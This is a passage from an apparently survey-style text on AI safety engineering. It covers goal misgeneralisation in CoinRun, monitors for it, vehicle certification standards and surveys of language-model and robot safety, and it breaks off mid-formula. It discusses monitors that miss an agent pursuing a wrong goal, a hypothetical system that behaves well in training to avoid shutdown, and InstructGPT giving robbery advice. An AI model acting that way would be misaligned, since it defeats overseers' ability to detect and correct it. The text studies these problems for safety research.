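More levels of the same kind do not help, and neither does a separate test set. An aviation engineer could test the agent on 72,500 new levels and obtain a valid bound on its error rate, but only for levels with the coin at the right-hand end. On other levels, the goal the agent appears to pursue depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training method, which is their tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favour goals that are easier to learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training that is ambiguous between two goals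 may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new conditions.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) showed that including a few training levels that separate the intended goal from a wrong one may not be enough to rule out an agent that pursues the wrong one. If such levels make up a share α of the training levels, and the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each of them and nothing on the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so developers accept any agent within some margin ε of it. If α is 1% and ε is 2%, they would accept the agent with the wrong goal. If 90% of levels in operation separate the goals, and the agent loses more than half of the possible reward on each,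 its average shortfall in operation exceeds 45%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed selecting training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward and what the agent earns. If a mouse has learned to run to a corner where the cheese usually lies, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the method selects more of those levels. In experiments with three maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of the total in two games and 1% in the third.

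They proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best average reward under any mix of levels. Existing methods only approximately minimise worst-case regret. In the cheese maze, all of them produced the right goal when 1% of the levels were separating levels. In a game with keys and chests, one of them estimated regret badly and did worse than ordinary training. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the separating levels and that the developers' level generator can produce them, which in the maze requires it to be able to vary the cheese's position.

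### Engineering tools applied to CoinRun

Defining the operational design domain (ODD) would have caught the CoinRun failure if the definition specified where the coin can be. If the ODD requires the coin to be at the right-hand end, the developers make no claim about other levels, although they still need a way to recognise those levels in operation. If the ODD allows any position, a completeness check finds that the training data cover only one, and the developers add the rest. Both cases depend on someone recognising that the coin's position might vary. Shah and colleagues consider this the main difficulty with diverse training data, since countless features of the world stay fixed during training. For instance, a scheduling assistant trained before 2020 would have had no examples from a pandemic.

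In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested uncertainty estimates and an out-of-distribution detector, each on 1,000 levels. When either one raised an alarm, an expert agent trained with randomly placed coins chose the next action.

The uncertainty estimates used the probabilities the agent assigned to its possible actions, on the assumption that an agent would be less sure what to do in an unfamiliar situation. All five versions got more coins than the agent did alone. But most of the alarms came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin. Few came when it met the coin in the middle of a level, where an agent that has learned to move right has no reason to be uncertain.

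The OOD detector, Deep-SVDD, learns a compact region that contains the training inputs and measures how far a new input lies from its centre. It was only slightly better than the uncertainty estimates when it used the game's images, possibly because the coin takes up few pixels. It did better with the agent's neuron values, but Trinh and colleagues found no connection between its alarms and the coin. Calling the expert at random moments worked about as well as the OOD detector and significantly better than the uncertainty estimates.

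Trinh and colleagues trained two monitors on the test levels to find out how good a monitor could be. Developers could not do this for conditions they had not foreseen. The monitor that used the images called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The monitor that used the agent's neuron values called for help 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to call near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network does not seem to represent the coin at all. If so, monitors that rely on the network's neuron values, as many OOD detectors do, cannot detect a misplaced coin. The evidence comes from one game, one training method and one type of OOD detector. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark that covers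 more environments.

An uncertainty estimate is more useful if it concerns the goal rather than the next action. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 new levels without any reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compared images from these levels with those from training and produced two hypotheses, that the reward had come from reaching the end or from touching the coin. A person could pick the right one from two pictures. After further training on that hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, without a person's choice, got it in 65.42%. ACE needs images from the new conditions before the system is deployed in them. It is also proprietary to Aligned AI, the company that ran the test, which makes the result harder for others to check.

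A proof of local robustness would not have helped, because an agent that moves right wherever the coin is can still be locally robust. Shah and colleagues' agent behaved the same way even when the coin disappeared, which should have changed its behaviour. Engineers could instead try to prove that the agent reaches the coin from the start of every level, wherever the coin is. The proof would fail, and the attempt could give them a level in which the agent runs past the coin. But they would need a mathematical model of the game over hundreds of steps, and they would have to know already that the coin might move to write this requirement.

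### An incomplete specification or a wrong goal?

Safety engineers can class the CoinRun failure as a functional insufficiency, because nothing had broken and the developers had not specified that the agent must find the coin in any position. Mohseni and colleagues had already described a mismatch between designers' objectives and what a model learns, and one of their remedies, better coverage in the training data, worked in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues class goal misgeneralisation as a type of robustness failure. They include image classifiers, such as one that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. An engineer would call this a fault in the data, and would gain little from adding that the network had the goal of detecting rulers.

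Alignment researchers reply that the specification in CoinRun was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin. This part of the disagreement is mostly about words, because alignment researchers usually mean the reward function by "specification", while engineers also mean the requirements on data and operating conditions. Shah and colleagues' explanation, that the feedback was accurate but left several goals possible, is compatible with both uses.

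Shah and colleagues' stronger argument is that a competent system with the wrong goal fails in a consistent direction. Engineers can filter out scattered errors, for example by tracking an object from one image to the next. But the agent that follows the wrong bot makes one mistake after another while appearing to navigate skilfully, so a monitor that checks for hesitation or erratic movement would not flag it. Shah and colleagues extend this argument to a hypothetical system that behaves well throughout training because it has learned that its operators would shut it down for bad behaviour. None of their experiments involved such deception.

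Some failures in unusual conditions have a simpler explanation than goal misgeneralisation. Deliberate design decisions, such as Uber's choice to build in a delay before braking, contributed heavily to the Tempe crash, which Armstrong and colleagues include among their examples of AI systems with substitute goals.

Describing errors as the result of a wrong goal is more useful for an agent that takes many actions in a row than for a network that labels single images, where it adds little information beyond the error rate. The goal "move right" correctly describes what the CoinRun agent did at a permeable wall, which it had never met in training. No error rate from the training levels could have predicted that behaviour.

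### Whether a network has a goal

Some researchers doubt that anyone can establish what a network's goal is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies technical and conceptual problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with finding them in a model's internal states, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. CoinRun illustrates the difficulty, because the agent and its critic learned different substitutes for the intended goal and several descriptions fit the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for the candidate goals.

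*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a formal measure of how goal-directed a system is. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Researchers can apply the measure to one known goal or to a class of candidate goals, so the result depends on which goals they consider.

The objection applies most strongly to claims about what goal a network really has, and less to Shah and colleagues' definition, which refers only to behaviour. An assessor who knows that a car follows lane markings even when they lead off the road can act on that knowledge without deciding whether the car has a goal.

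### Language models and agents

In an early experiment with a language model, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher (280 billion parameters) ten examples of simple sums with two unknown variables, in which the computer asked for each value before answering. When they asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" before giving the correct answer. It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to ask at least one question first.

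For most language models, researchers do not know exactly which answers earned a reward in training, so they find it hard to tell a misgeneralised goal from a badly specified one. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. It may have generalised from harmless questions, for which an informative answer was always right. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates goal misgeneralisation with an agent that ignores a coin. Its question-answering example, in which systems became better at convincing human evaluators but not at giving correct answers, is one of misspecification.

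The early experiments also show little about how common the problem is, because researchers designed most of them to produce it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more systematic. It covers more than 100 ways of training an agent in successive stages and tests each resulting agent in over 250 new environments, to predict from its training which goal it will pursue. It studies reinforcement learning agents, not language models, though developers also train language models in several stages.

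Language agents use a language model to carry out tasks with many steps. According to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), training on feedback may reward answers that merely look correct, and even a small difference from the intended objective can affect many later actions before anyone notices. One possible safeguard is a process reward model, which scores each step of a system's reasoning instead of only the final answer. The evidence for it comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge each step separately. According to the review, this evidence does not show that such a model could detect an agent taking correct steps towards the wrong objective.

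Good behaviour is also weak evidence about an agent's objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that this evidence weakens as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may behave well when doing so serves that objective. The paper therefore examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. It also cautions that the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems is still limited and often anecdotal.

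## Systematic reviews of certification and the new road-vehicle standards, 2021–2026

Since 2019, road-vehicle engineers have published several standards on functional insufficiencies, hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. In the same period, researchers reviewed the literature on certifying machine learning to see how much of it could help an authority approve a product.

### What the reviewers counted

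A systematic review uses fixed search terms and selection rules so that others can repeat it. For *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) searched seven databases for papers from January 2015 to September 2020, with an emphasis on transport. They got 13,464 results, most of them irrelevant, including a thesis that matched only because its declaration page contained the words "I certify that this thesis". After several rounds of filtering, two reviewers independently judged the remaining 1,463 papers. They both accepted 163 and disagreed about 300, so even with written rules it was hard to tell which research is relevant to certification. The final set contains 217 papers.

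Only 14 of the 217 papers propose a way to certify a whole system, and those 14 contain almost no practical case studies. Most of the others address a single problem, such as robustness. About 40% of the papers had authors or funding from industry, but this does not mean that anyone tried the methods on an industrial system. Most experiments used standard sets of small images, and only about a fifth of the data sets came from driving or aviation. Tambon and colleagues concluded that adapting methods to one industrial partner at a time was more realistic in the short term than writing uniform standards. Their own project had such partners, including Bombardier and Thales.

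Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, suspected that researchers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems faster than they were checking its safety. In 16 journals and conferences, they found about as many papers on checking safety as on using machine learning in these systems. In two further conferences, on intelligent vehicles and transport, they found far fewer on safety. The IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium had published no paper in six years on the safety of systems with learned components. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because safety engineers often publish at their own conferences, which were among the original 16.

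*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) is a broader survey, but it has no search protocol, so readers cannot check how representative its sources are.

| Review | Selection | Papers | Categories | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tambon and colleagues | Keyword search of seven databases | 217 | Robustness; uncertainty; explainability; verification; safe reinforcement learning; direct certification | Few realistic cases; rigorous guarantees only for robustness; little work across categories |
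| Askarpour and colleagues | Manual search of 16 journals and conferences | 140 | Machine learning in the design of critical systems (38); safety of systems that contain it (36); machine learning as a tool for safety analysis (74); some papers count twice | Safety of learned components in vehicles |
| Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues | No stated protocol | No stated total | AI in the product; AI that keeps learning in operation; AI as a development tool | Data management; errors in training; unqualified tools; testing of autonomous systems |

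The totals depend heavily on the selection rules. Tambon and colleagues included general robustness research if it could apply to transport, whereas Askarpour and colleagues mostly looked for safety terms in titles. Wang and Chung (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in safety-critical systems*, selected 92 articles and sorted them into three themes: interpretable methods, explanations of model behaviour, and safe learning.

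### AI behind a conventional checker

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues found AI techniques in certified industrial systems. Their main example is a railway signalling system from the 1980s that met SIL 4. It relied on a safety bag, a separately certified program that checks each result before it takes effect.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, generalises this idea. It has three classes of AI technology, which Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe from the draft:

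- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology under existing safety standards, for example because they can formally verify it.
- **Class II:** existing standards do not fit, but additional measures, such as a safety bag, make up for this.
- **Class III:** existing standards do not fit, and the known measures are not enough.

The report also sorts uses of AI into four levels. A network that triggers the brakes performs a safety function, which puts it at level A. A program that generates test cases is a development tool, at level B. Other functions are at level C if they could interfere with a safety function and at level D if they cannot. The same network could therefore need a full safety argument in one product and very little in another.

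A safety bag works well for railway signals because engineers can write down what is forbidden, such as two trains on the same section of track. For a camera network, a checker can reject a command to exceed the speed limit, but it cannot tell that the network has missed a pedestrian unless it has another way to detect people. If no adequate safeguard exists, the system stays in Class III, and the driver remains responsible for safety and must pay attention.

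### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, appeared as a preliminary specification in 2019 and in full in 2022. It divides driving scenarios into four areas, illustrated here for an automatic emergency brake:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car brakes | Low sun blinds the camera, as developers saw in tests |
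| Unknown | An untested type of pushchair, which the network happens to recognise | An untested type of mobility scooter, which the network misses |

Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its operational design domain (ODD). They look for unknown ones through simulation, road tests and analysis of what might trigger a failure, so that they can address those too. They must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

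Statisticians can estimate how often unknown scenarios will appear, even though nobody can list them. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of events observed. If test drivers record 10,000 unusual events, and 20 types occur only once, that chance is about 0.2%. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles the test drives, and it does not measure how dangerous a new type would be.

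Some people in a company may also know of a scenario that the design leaves out, as happened at Uber with pedestrians away from crosswalks. The four areas help only if the company passes such knowledge to its designers.

Tambon and colleagues valued the 2019 version for recognising that an algorithm can work as trained but not as intended. They objected that it had no strict criteria for problems specific to machine learning, such as adversarial examples and inputs unlike the training data.

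### From a vehicle requirement to training data

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills part of this gap by adapting ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. As in AMLAS, engineers turn the safety requirements from the vehicle's hazard analysis into measurable requirements on the AI component, then derive requirements on the data. Each data set has its own lifecycle of requirements, design, collection, verification, safety analysis and maintenance. Test results and analyses support an assurance argument, and monitoring continues after the vehicle is sold.

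In an example with invented numbers, a manufacturer allows perception errors to keep a car from braking for a pedestrian at a crossing in at most one of ten million encounters. If the radar detects 99% of the pedestrians the camera misses, the camera network may fail in up to one encounter in 100,000.

The network must also detect the pedestrian early enough. For a speed v, a delay t and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

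d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 50 kilometres an hour, with a delay of one second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 13.9 + 19.3, or about 33 metres. The model must therefore detect pedestrians at 33 metres or more, with at most one failure in 100,000 encounters, in all conditions within the ODD. The data must include pedestrians at that distance and beyond, among them people with wheelchairs and pushchairs, in every permitted kind of weather and light, and their positions must be labelled accurately.

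This lets an assessor see the assumptions. The radar figure applies only to encounters in which the camera has already failed, and heavy rain may affect both sensors. If the radar catches only 90% of the camera's misses, the car fails ten times as often as the manufacturer allowed. A claim of one failure in 100,000 is also hard to test, because the rule of three requires 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. Many developers will have far fewer, so they have to support the claim with indirect evidence, such as data coverage and robustness tests.

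Monitoring after sale is also indirect, because a car cannot record the pedestrians it fails to detect. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) suggests substitutes such as disagreement between several networks, along with weather, time of day and speed, which affect how well perception works.

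ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the older standards. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues explain that a learned perception function needs ISO 21448 for its intended behaviour, the AI documents for the learned part, and ISO 26262 for the electronics and software that run it.

### Safety cases for driverless cars

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The manufacturer must write a safety case, and an independent assessor must examine it. The standard lists topics the case must address but sets no minimum level of driving performance. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test whether the claims in the case still hold. For example, if a case assumes that pedestrians rarely step out from behind parked cars on a certain route, the manufacturer can count how often they do.

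UL 4600 is voluntary. The first worldwide rules for driverless cars came on 24 June 2026, when a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted identical requirements under two treaties. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in the Korea Herald, a vehicle approved in one member country of the 1958 agreement can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not members of that agreement, but they voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

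WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month. The secretary of the responsible UN working party told AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027, which fits the six months that members of the 1958 agreement have to object to a new regulation.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft requires a manufacturer's safety case to consist of claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal as requiring the safety case to show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible. Authorities also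 audit the company's safety management. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, report serious occurrences and record safety-relevant data.

Exactly what counts as sufficient evidence may depend on a separate guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft intended to help authorities and inspection bodies in different countries apply the rules consistently. The guidance explains the requirements for safety cases but adds no new obligations. A revised version is due in September 2026.

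### Should the rules set a number?

Critics can object that a manufacturer could follow every step in these documents and still set itself a lax limit. ISO 21448 requires developers to define when the remaining risk is acceptable, but lets them choose the value. The UN rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The American law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft relies on a safety case instead of a single performance metric. The German trade magazine Autohaus considers the demands on driving skill modest in *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*. Without a required value, developers may borrow one, as the SMIRK team did when it took its 93% accuracy target from an example in AMLAS.

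Defenders of the approach can reply that the right limit depends on the vehicle and its use. A shuttle travelling at 20 kilometres an hour, with the same delay and brakes as the car above, stops in about nine metres. A network that detects pedestrians reliably only within 20 metres could be good enough for the shuttle but dangerous in the car. A single accuracy requirement would be too strict for the shuttle or too lenient for the car. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues also warn that developers who concentrate on numerical targets may neglect hazards in the whole system.

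This reply is convincing for a network but much less so for a complete vehicle. An authority can limit how often a car may injure pedestrians without knowing how the car detects them. ISO 26262 already gives numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than one per 100 million hours at its highest level. But engineers can calculate hardware failure rates in advance, and they cannot do the same for a learned system's crashes.

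Some limits become practical to check after approval, however. If a fleet drove about 14 million miles without a crash causing serious injury or worse, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes is below Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. A hundred cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need almost three years to cover that distance. A fleet as safe as Waymo reports its own to be, with 0.01 such crashes per million miles, would have an 87% chance of completing it without one. The monitoring that the UN rules require could supply these data, so authorities could approve a small fleet based on its safety case and make expansion depend on its measured injury rate.

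## Surveys of foundation models in driving, robotics and embodied agents, 2023–2026

The standards for cars and aircraft assume that developers know a model's purpose before they train it. Engineers can write requirements for a pedestrian detector because it has one task. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and adapt it to many tasks, so it has no single task to write requirements for. The first foundation models in wide public use were large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In 2023, the group that had surveyed neural network verification in 2018 examined which of the older methods would still work on large language models.

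### Which methods carry over to language models

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, approached the subject "through the Lens of Verification and Validation". Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against its users' needs. They sorted the known vulnerabilities into three classes:

| Class | What it includes | Example |
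|---|---|---|
| Inherent issues | Factual and reasoning errors, cost and energy use, doubts about copyright and consent in the training data | Four of five chatbots, told that Adam's wife is Eve and his daughter is Alice, called Alice Eve's granddaughter |
| Attacks | Altered text that misleads the model, poisoned training data, hidden triggers, theft of private information | Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay after a day because users had taught it racist language |
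| Unintended bugs | Exposure of users' data, bias | A fault in an open-source library may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers |

These classes do not match the ones that car engineers use. The payment leak came from conventional code, so conventional software testing applies to it. Huang and colleagues count bias as a bug because better training data could fix it. But under ISO 21448, an engineer would call both bias and factual errors functional insufficiencies, because nothing in the model has broken.

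The survey groups methods into four classes: falsification and evaluation, which search for failures; verification; run-time monitoring; and regulation and ethical use. Because verification is resource-intensive, developers may need it only for models that have already passed falsification and evaluation.

Huang and colleagues describe testing with two functions, M(x) for the model's response to an input x and H(x) for a person's. An oracle, meaning any procedure for judging answers, decides whether the two responses are similar enough. The model passes if its share of acceptable responses exceeds a threshold. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next. If a model answers a certain prompt dangerously 1% of the time, testers would have to repeat that prompt about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing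 a dangerous answer.

Their judgement on the older techniques, as things stood in 2023, was mostly discouraging:

| Technique | Prospects for large language models |
|---|---|
| Proofs that use the network's weights | Impractical, because the models are too large |
| Proofs that use only the network's answers | More feasible in principle, but existing methods for text do not scale |
| Coverage-guided testing | Needs new measures based on the inputs, and texts have no natural order |
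| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Lacks an agreed definition for models that generate text |
| Detection of manipulated inputs | Could carry over if the monitor can read neuron values or explanations |
| Checks on outputs | Possible for particular tasks, such as program verification for code and theorem provers for mathematics |

The existing proofs concerned small models that classify text, for example as positive or negative reviews. A 20-word review in which each word has five synonyms has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Interval arithmetic can cover them all at once by enclosing the numerical codes for each word and its synonyms in a box, but it requires access to the model's weights.

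The RanMASK voting method needs only the model's outputs. It makes many copies of the review, hides most of the words in each at random, classifies every copy and takes the most common label. Suppose each copy shows two of the review's 20 words, and 70% of copies are classified as "positive". An attacker who replaces two words can affect only the copies that show at least one of them. At least one replaced word appears in 37 of the 190 possible pairs, or 19.5%, so "positive" keeps at least 50.5% of the votes and still wins. With three replaced words, the affected share rises to 28.4%, and the win is no longer guaranteed.

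Voting works because the classifier has only a few labels. A chatbot may give ten differently worded but correct answers to the same question, and a vote among them has no obvious meaning. Huang and colleagues also suggest compressing language models until verification tools can handle them. This would take a lot of compression, since these models commonly have more than ten billion parameters, about 70 times as many as the image network VGG-16. A proof about the compressed model also may not hold for the original, just as testing an aircraft's neural network before conversion does not cover the converted version used in flight.

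In practice, developers relied on two other safeguards, reinforcement learning from human feedback and guardrails. In the first, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Huang and colleagues report that models trained this way gave fewer toxic answers, but this result gives an assessor no upper bound on the remaining failures. They consider guardrails, which make a chatbot refuse certain requests, only "a very thin layer of protection".

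### When nobody can list the inputs, tasks or conditions

The main difficulty with text is that a small change can alter its meaning. A tiny change to the pixels of a camera image should not change the right answer, but adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse it. Local robustness therefore makes sense for an instruction only if someone first decides which changes preserve its meaning. The number of possible texts is a lesser difficulty. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of length 20, which is vastly fewer than the number of possible camera images.

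Correct answers are also harder to define. A tester can label a picture "pedestrian" and compare the network's output with the label, but the correct response H(x) to the instruction "tidy the kitchen" depends on whom the tester asks.

Open-ended tasks change the order of development too. In the V-model, engineers write the requirements before they build the system, but with an assistant that follows instructions, the user writes the most specific requirement after the product has entered service. Engineers also cannot rate the severity of a hazard without knowing the task, since the same arm movement is harmless when the robot is holding a towel and dangerous when it is holding a knife. If they assumed the worst case throughout, a household robot would need the most rigorous development for everything it does.

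A rough count shows how large the operational design domain (ODD) can become for a household robot that follows instructions. Suppose that a home contains 1,000 kinds of object and that the robot knows 50 actions that involve two of them, such as pouring one into another. It could then receive almost 50 million different instructions, before anyone varies the lighting, the clutter or the people in the room. Testing each instruction once, at one test a minute, would take 95 years. By comparison, the road sign example in AMLAS had 16,856 combinations.

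Aviation engineers hold that any statistical guarantee first requires detecting unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues point out that researchers usually cannot see a language model's training data, so they cannot tell whether a test input is unfamiliar.

### From camera image to motor command

Robots raise these problems in physical form. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a camera image and an instruction and produces a movement. *VLSA* (2025) describes three stages, encoding, fusion and decoding. For a robot arm told to put a cup on a shelf, a typical sequence would be:

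1. An image encoder divides the picture into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers. A language encoder does the same with the words.
2. The network's middle layers combine the two, so that the word "cup" affects how the model treats the squares that show a cup.
3. A decoder produces the next small movement, often as seven numbers: three for the gripper's change of position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it.
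4. A conventional controller turns these numbers into commands for the motors in each joint.
5. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture and the cycle starts again.

Some models choose each of the seven numbers from 256 steps, the way a language model chooses its next word. If the gripper can move up to 10 centimetres per cycle in either direction along an axis, the steps cover 20 centimetres and each is about 0.8 millimetres. In a car, the output could be a planned path, or steering and acceleration.

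Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and images, then train it further on recorded robot movements. The resulting model can follow instructions that were not in the recordings. In 2017, Salay and colleagues wanted ISO 26262 to discourage this kind of design, in which a single network goes from image to action. Such a network has no separate object detector to which an engineer could attach a requirement such as "find 93% of cups within two metres".

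### How the driving and robotics surveys divide the risks

Three surveys from the summer and autumn of 2026 cover embodied AI, the study of robots, vehicles and other machines that learn and act in the physical world. They divide the subject differently.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) divides a system into four layers. For a self-driving car, the physical layer contains the cameras, steering and brakes. The middleware layer contains the operating system, drivers and internal communication. The algorithm layer covers perception, prediction and planning, and the cloud layer covers maps, fleet data and software updates. A fault in one layer can cause harm through another. For example, a stray reflection can create a ghost obstacle in the sensor data, and the planner can respond by making the car brake hard unnecessarily. An attacker with a laser can cause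 the same sequence of events, so Feng and colleagues treat safety and security together.

They also trace three kinds of safety, each of which adds to the ones before it:

- **Functional safety** deals with faults in components. Its standards are IEC 61508 and ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots.
- **Physical safety** deals with contact between people and robots that work side by side. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on the force and pressure a human body can take.
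- **Behavioural safety** deals with bad decisions by a machine in which nothing has failed. Feng and colleagues name UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 as the main standards so far, and leave ISO/PAS 8800 out of this list.

Feng and colleagues define safety as requiring a system to stay controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned, where aligned means that its behaviour agrees with human intent. These attributes overlap substantially with those of an earlier alignment framework, but Feng and colleagues treat recovery separately from robustness because a robot often cannot undo what it has done. They propose measuring alignment by the rate at which a system completes tasks under a reward model that reflects human preferences. This measure is weaker than their definition, because a system with a misgeneralised goal can score well until conditions change.

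Feng and colleagues also compare 24 earlier surveys. The four on autonomous-vehicle safety date from 2015 to 2022. They judge that the latest, by Sun, Yu and Zhang, thoroughly covers a connected car's sensors, internal systems and cloud services, partly covers its driving algorithms, and does not cover behavioural safety. They state that no earlier survey rigorously covers all four layers, but their table gives a Chinese survey from 2025 full marks on every layer. They also give their own survey full marks in all seven categories.

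*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026) also describes four layers, but they are kinds of work rather than parts of a machine. The model layer proposes actions, the system layer carries them out safely, the evidence layer justifies claims about the system, and the deployment layer keeps those claims valid through monitoring and controlled updates. The goal is "sustained safe success", so a robot fails if it completes its task unsafely or refuses every request.

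The framework takes much of its method from self-driving cars: stated operating conditions, tests organised by scenario, fallback behaviour and assurance cases. Research on safe learning supplies its distinction between a safety preference, which ranks acceptable actions by risk, and a safety constraint, which forbids an action. It grades systems from T0, with no substantiated trustworthiness, to T5, where trust survives controlled changes to the system. The grades depend on how strong a claim the evidence supports, unlike EASA's aviation levels, which depend on how much authority the AI has. Each grade applies only to a specified robot, set of tasks, environment and division of authority. This restores something like an ODD, although developers still have to decide which tasks belong in the set. The grades are proposed for research and comparison and have no force in certification.

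*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) covers systems that use a world model to predict the results of their actions before acting. A world model is a learned model of how the surroundings will change under each possible action. For example, the driving model Vista takes camera images, the road layout and planned actions, and generates video of the predicted traffic. A planner can compare several of these predictions and choose the action with the best outcome.

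Liu and colleagues sort threats by the stage at which they enter, from data collection and training through prediction and action to the system's long-term memory, and name the property each threat damages. Three of the seven properties are that the model represents the present accurately, that its predictions obey physics, and that it does not rank a dangerous future above a safe one. The survey is about attackers, but ordinary errors can damage the same properties. If a world model generates training data for other robots, one error about which objects are safe to grasp can spread to all of them.

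| | Feng and colleagues | *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides risks by | Part of the machine | Kind of work needed to justify trust | Stage in the life of the world model |
| Main concern | Faults and attacks that spread between layers | Claims that go beyond the evidence | Corrupted predictions that make danger look safe |
| Draws from engineering | Standards for industrial equipment, robots and vehicles | Assurance practice for self-driving cars | Security analysis of sensors, control systems and software supply |
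| Draws from alignment and safe learning | Alignment with human intent, safe reinforcement learning | Safety preferences and constraints | Reinforcement learning that avoids predicted harm |

All three warn that a system can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe on its own. For example, a vehicle's emergency brake may be safe only if commands arrive within 0.2 seconds, while the computer that sends them sometimes takes 0.5 seconds. The car then stops too late, even though each component passed its own tests.

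### SafeVLA and safety limits in training

One way to make a robot safer is to build limits into its training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this with SPOC, a model that had learned to find, pick up and fetch objects from millions of frames of expert demonstrations. They trained it further in simulated homes, with a reward for completing the task and separate costs for doing damage. The aim was to

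maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every constraint i,

where π is the robot's policy, J its expected total reward, Cᵢ its expected total cost of type i, and bᵢ the limit on that cost.

The first version of the paper defines two types of cost. The object cost at each time step is the number of unrelated objects that have moved or turned by more than a set amount, capped at 2. The robot cost covers the robot's own safety, which untrained models put at risk by repeatedly hitting walls and other fixed structures.

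Training methods of this type usually turn the limit into an adjustable penalty λ and maximise

J(π) − λ[C(π) − b].

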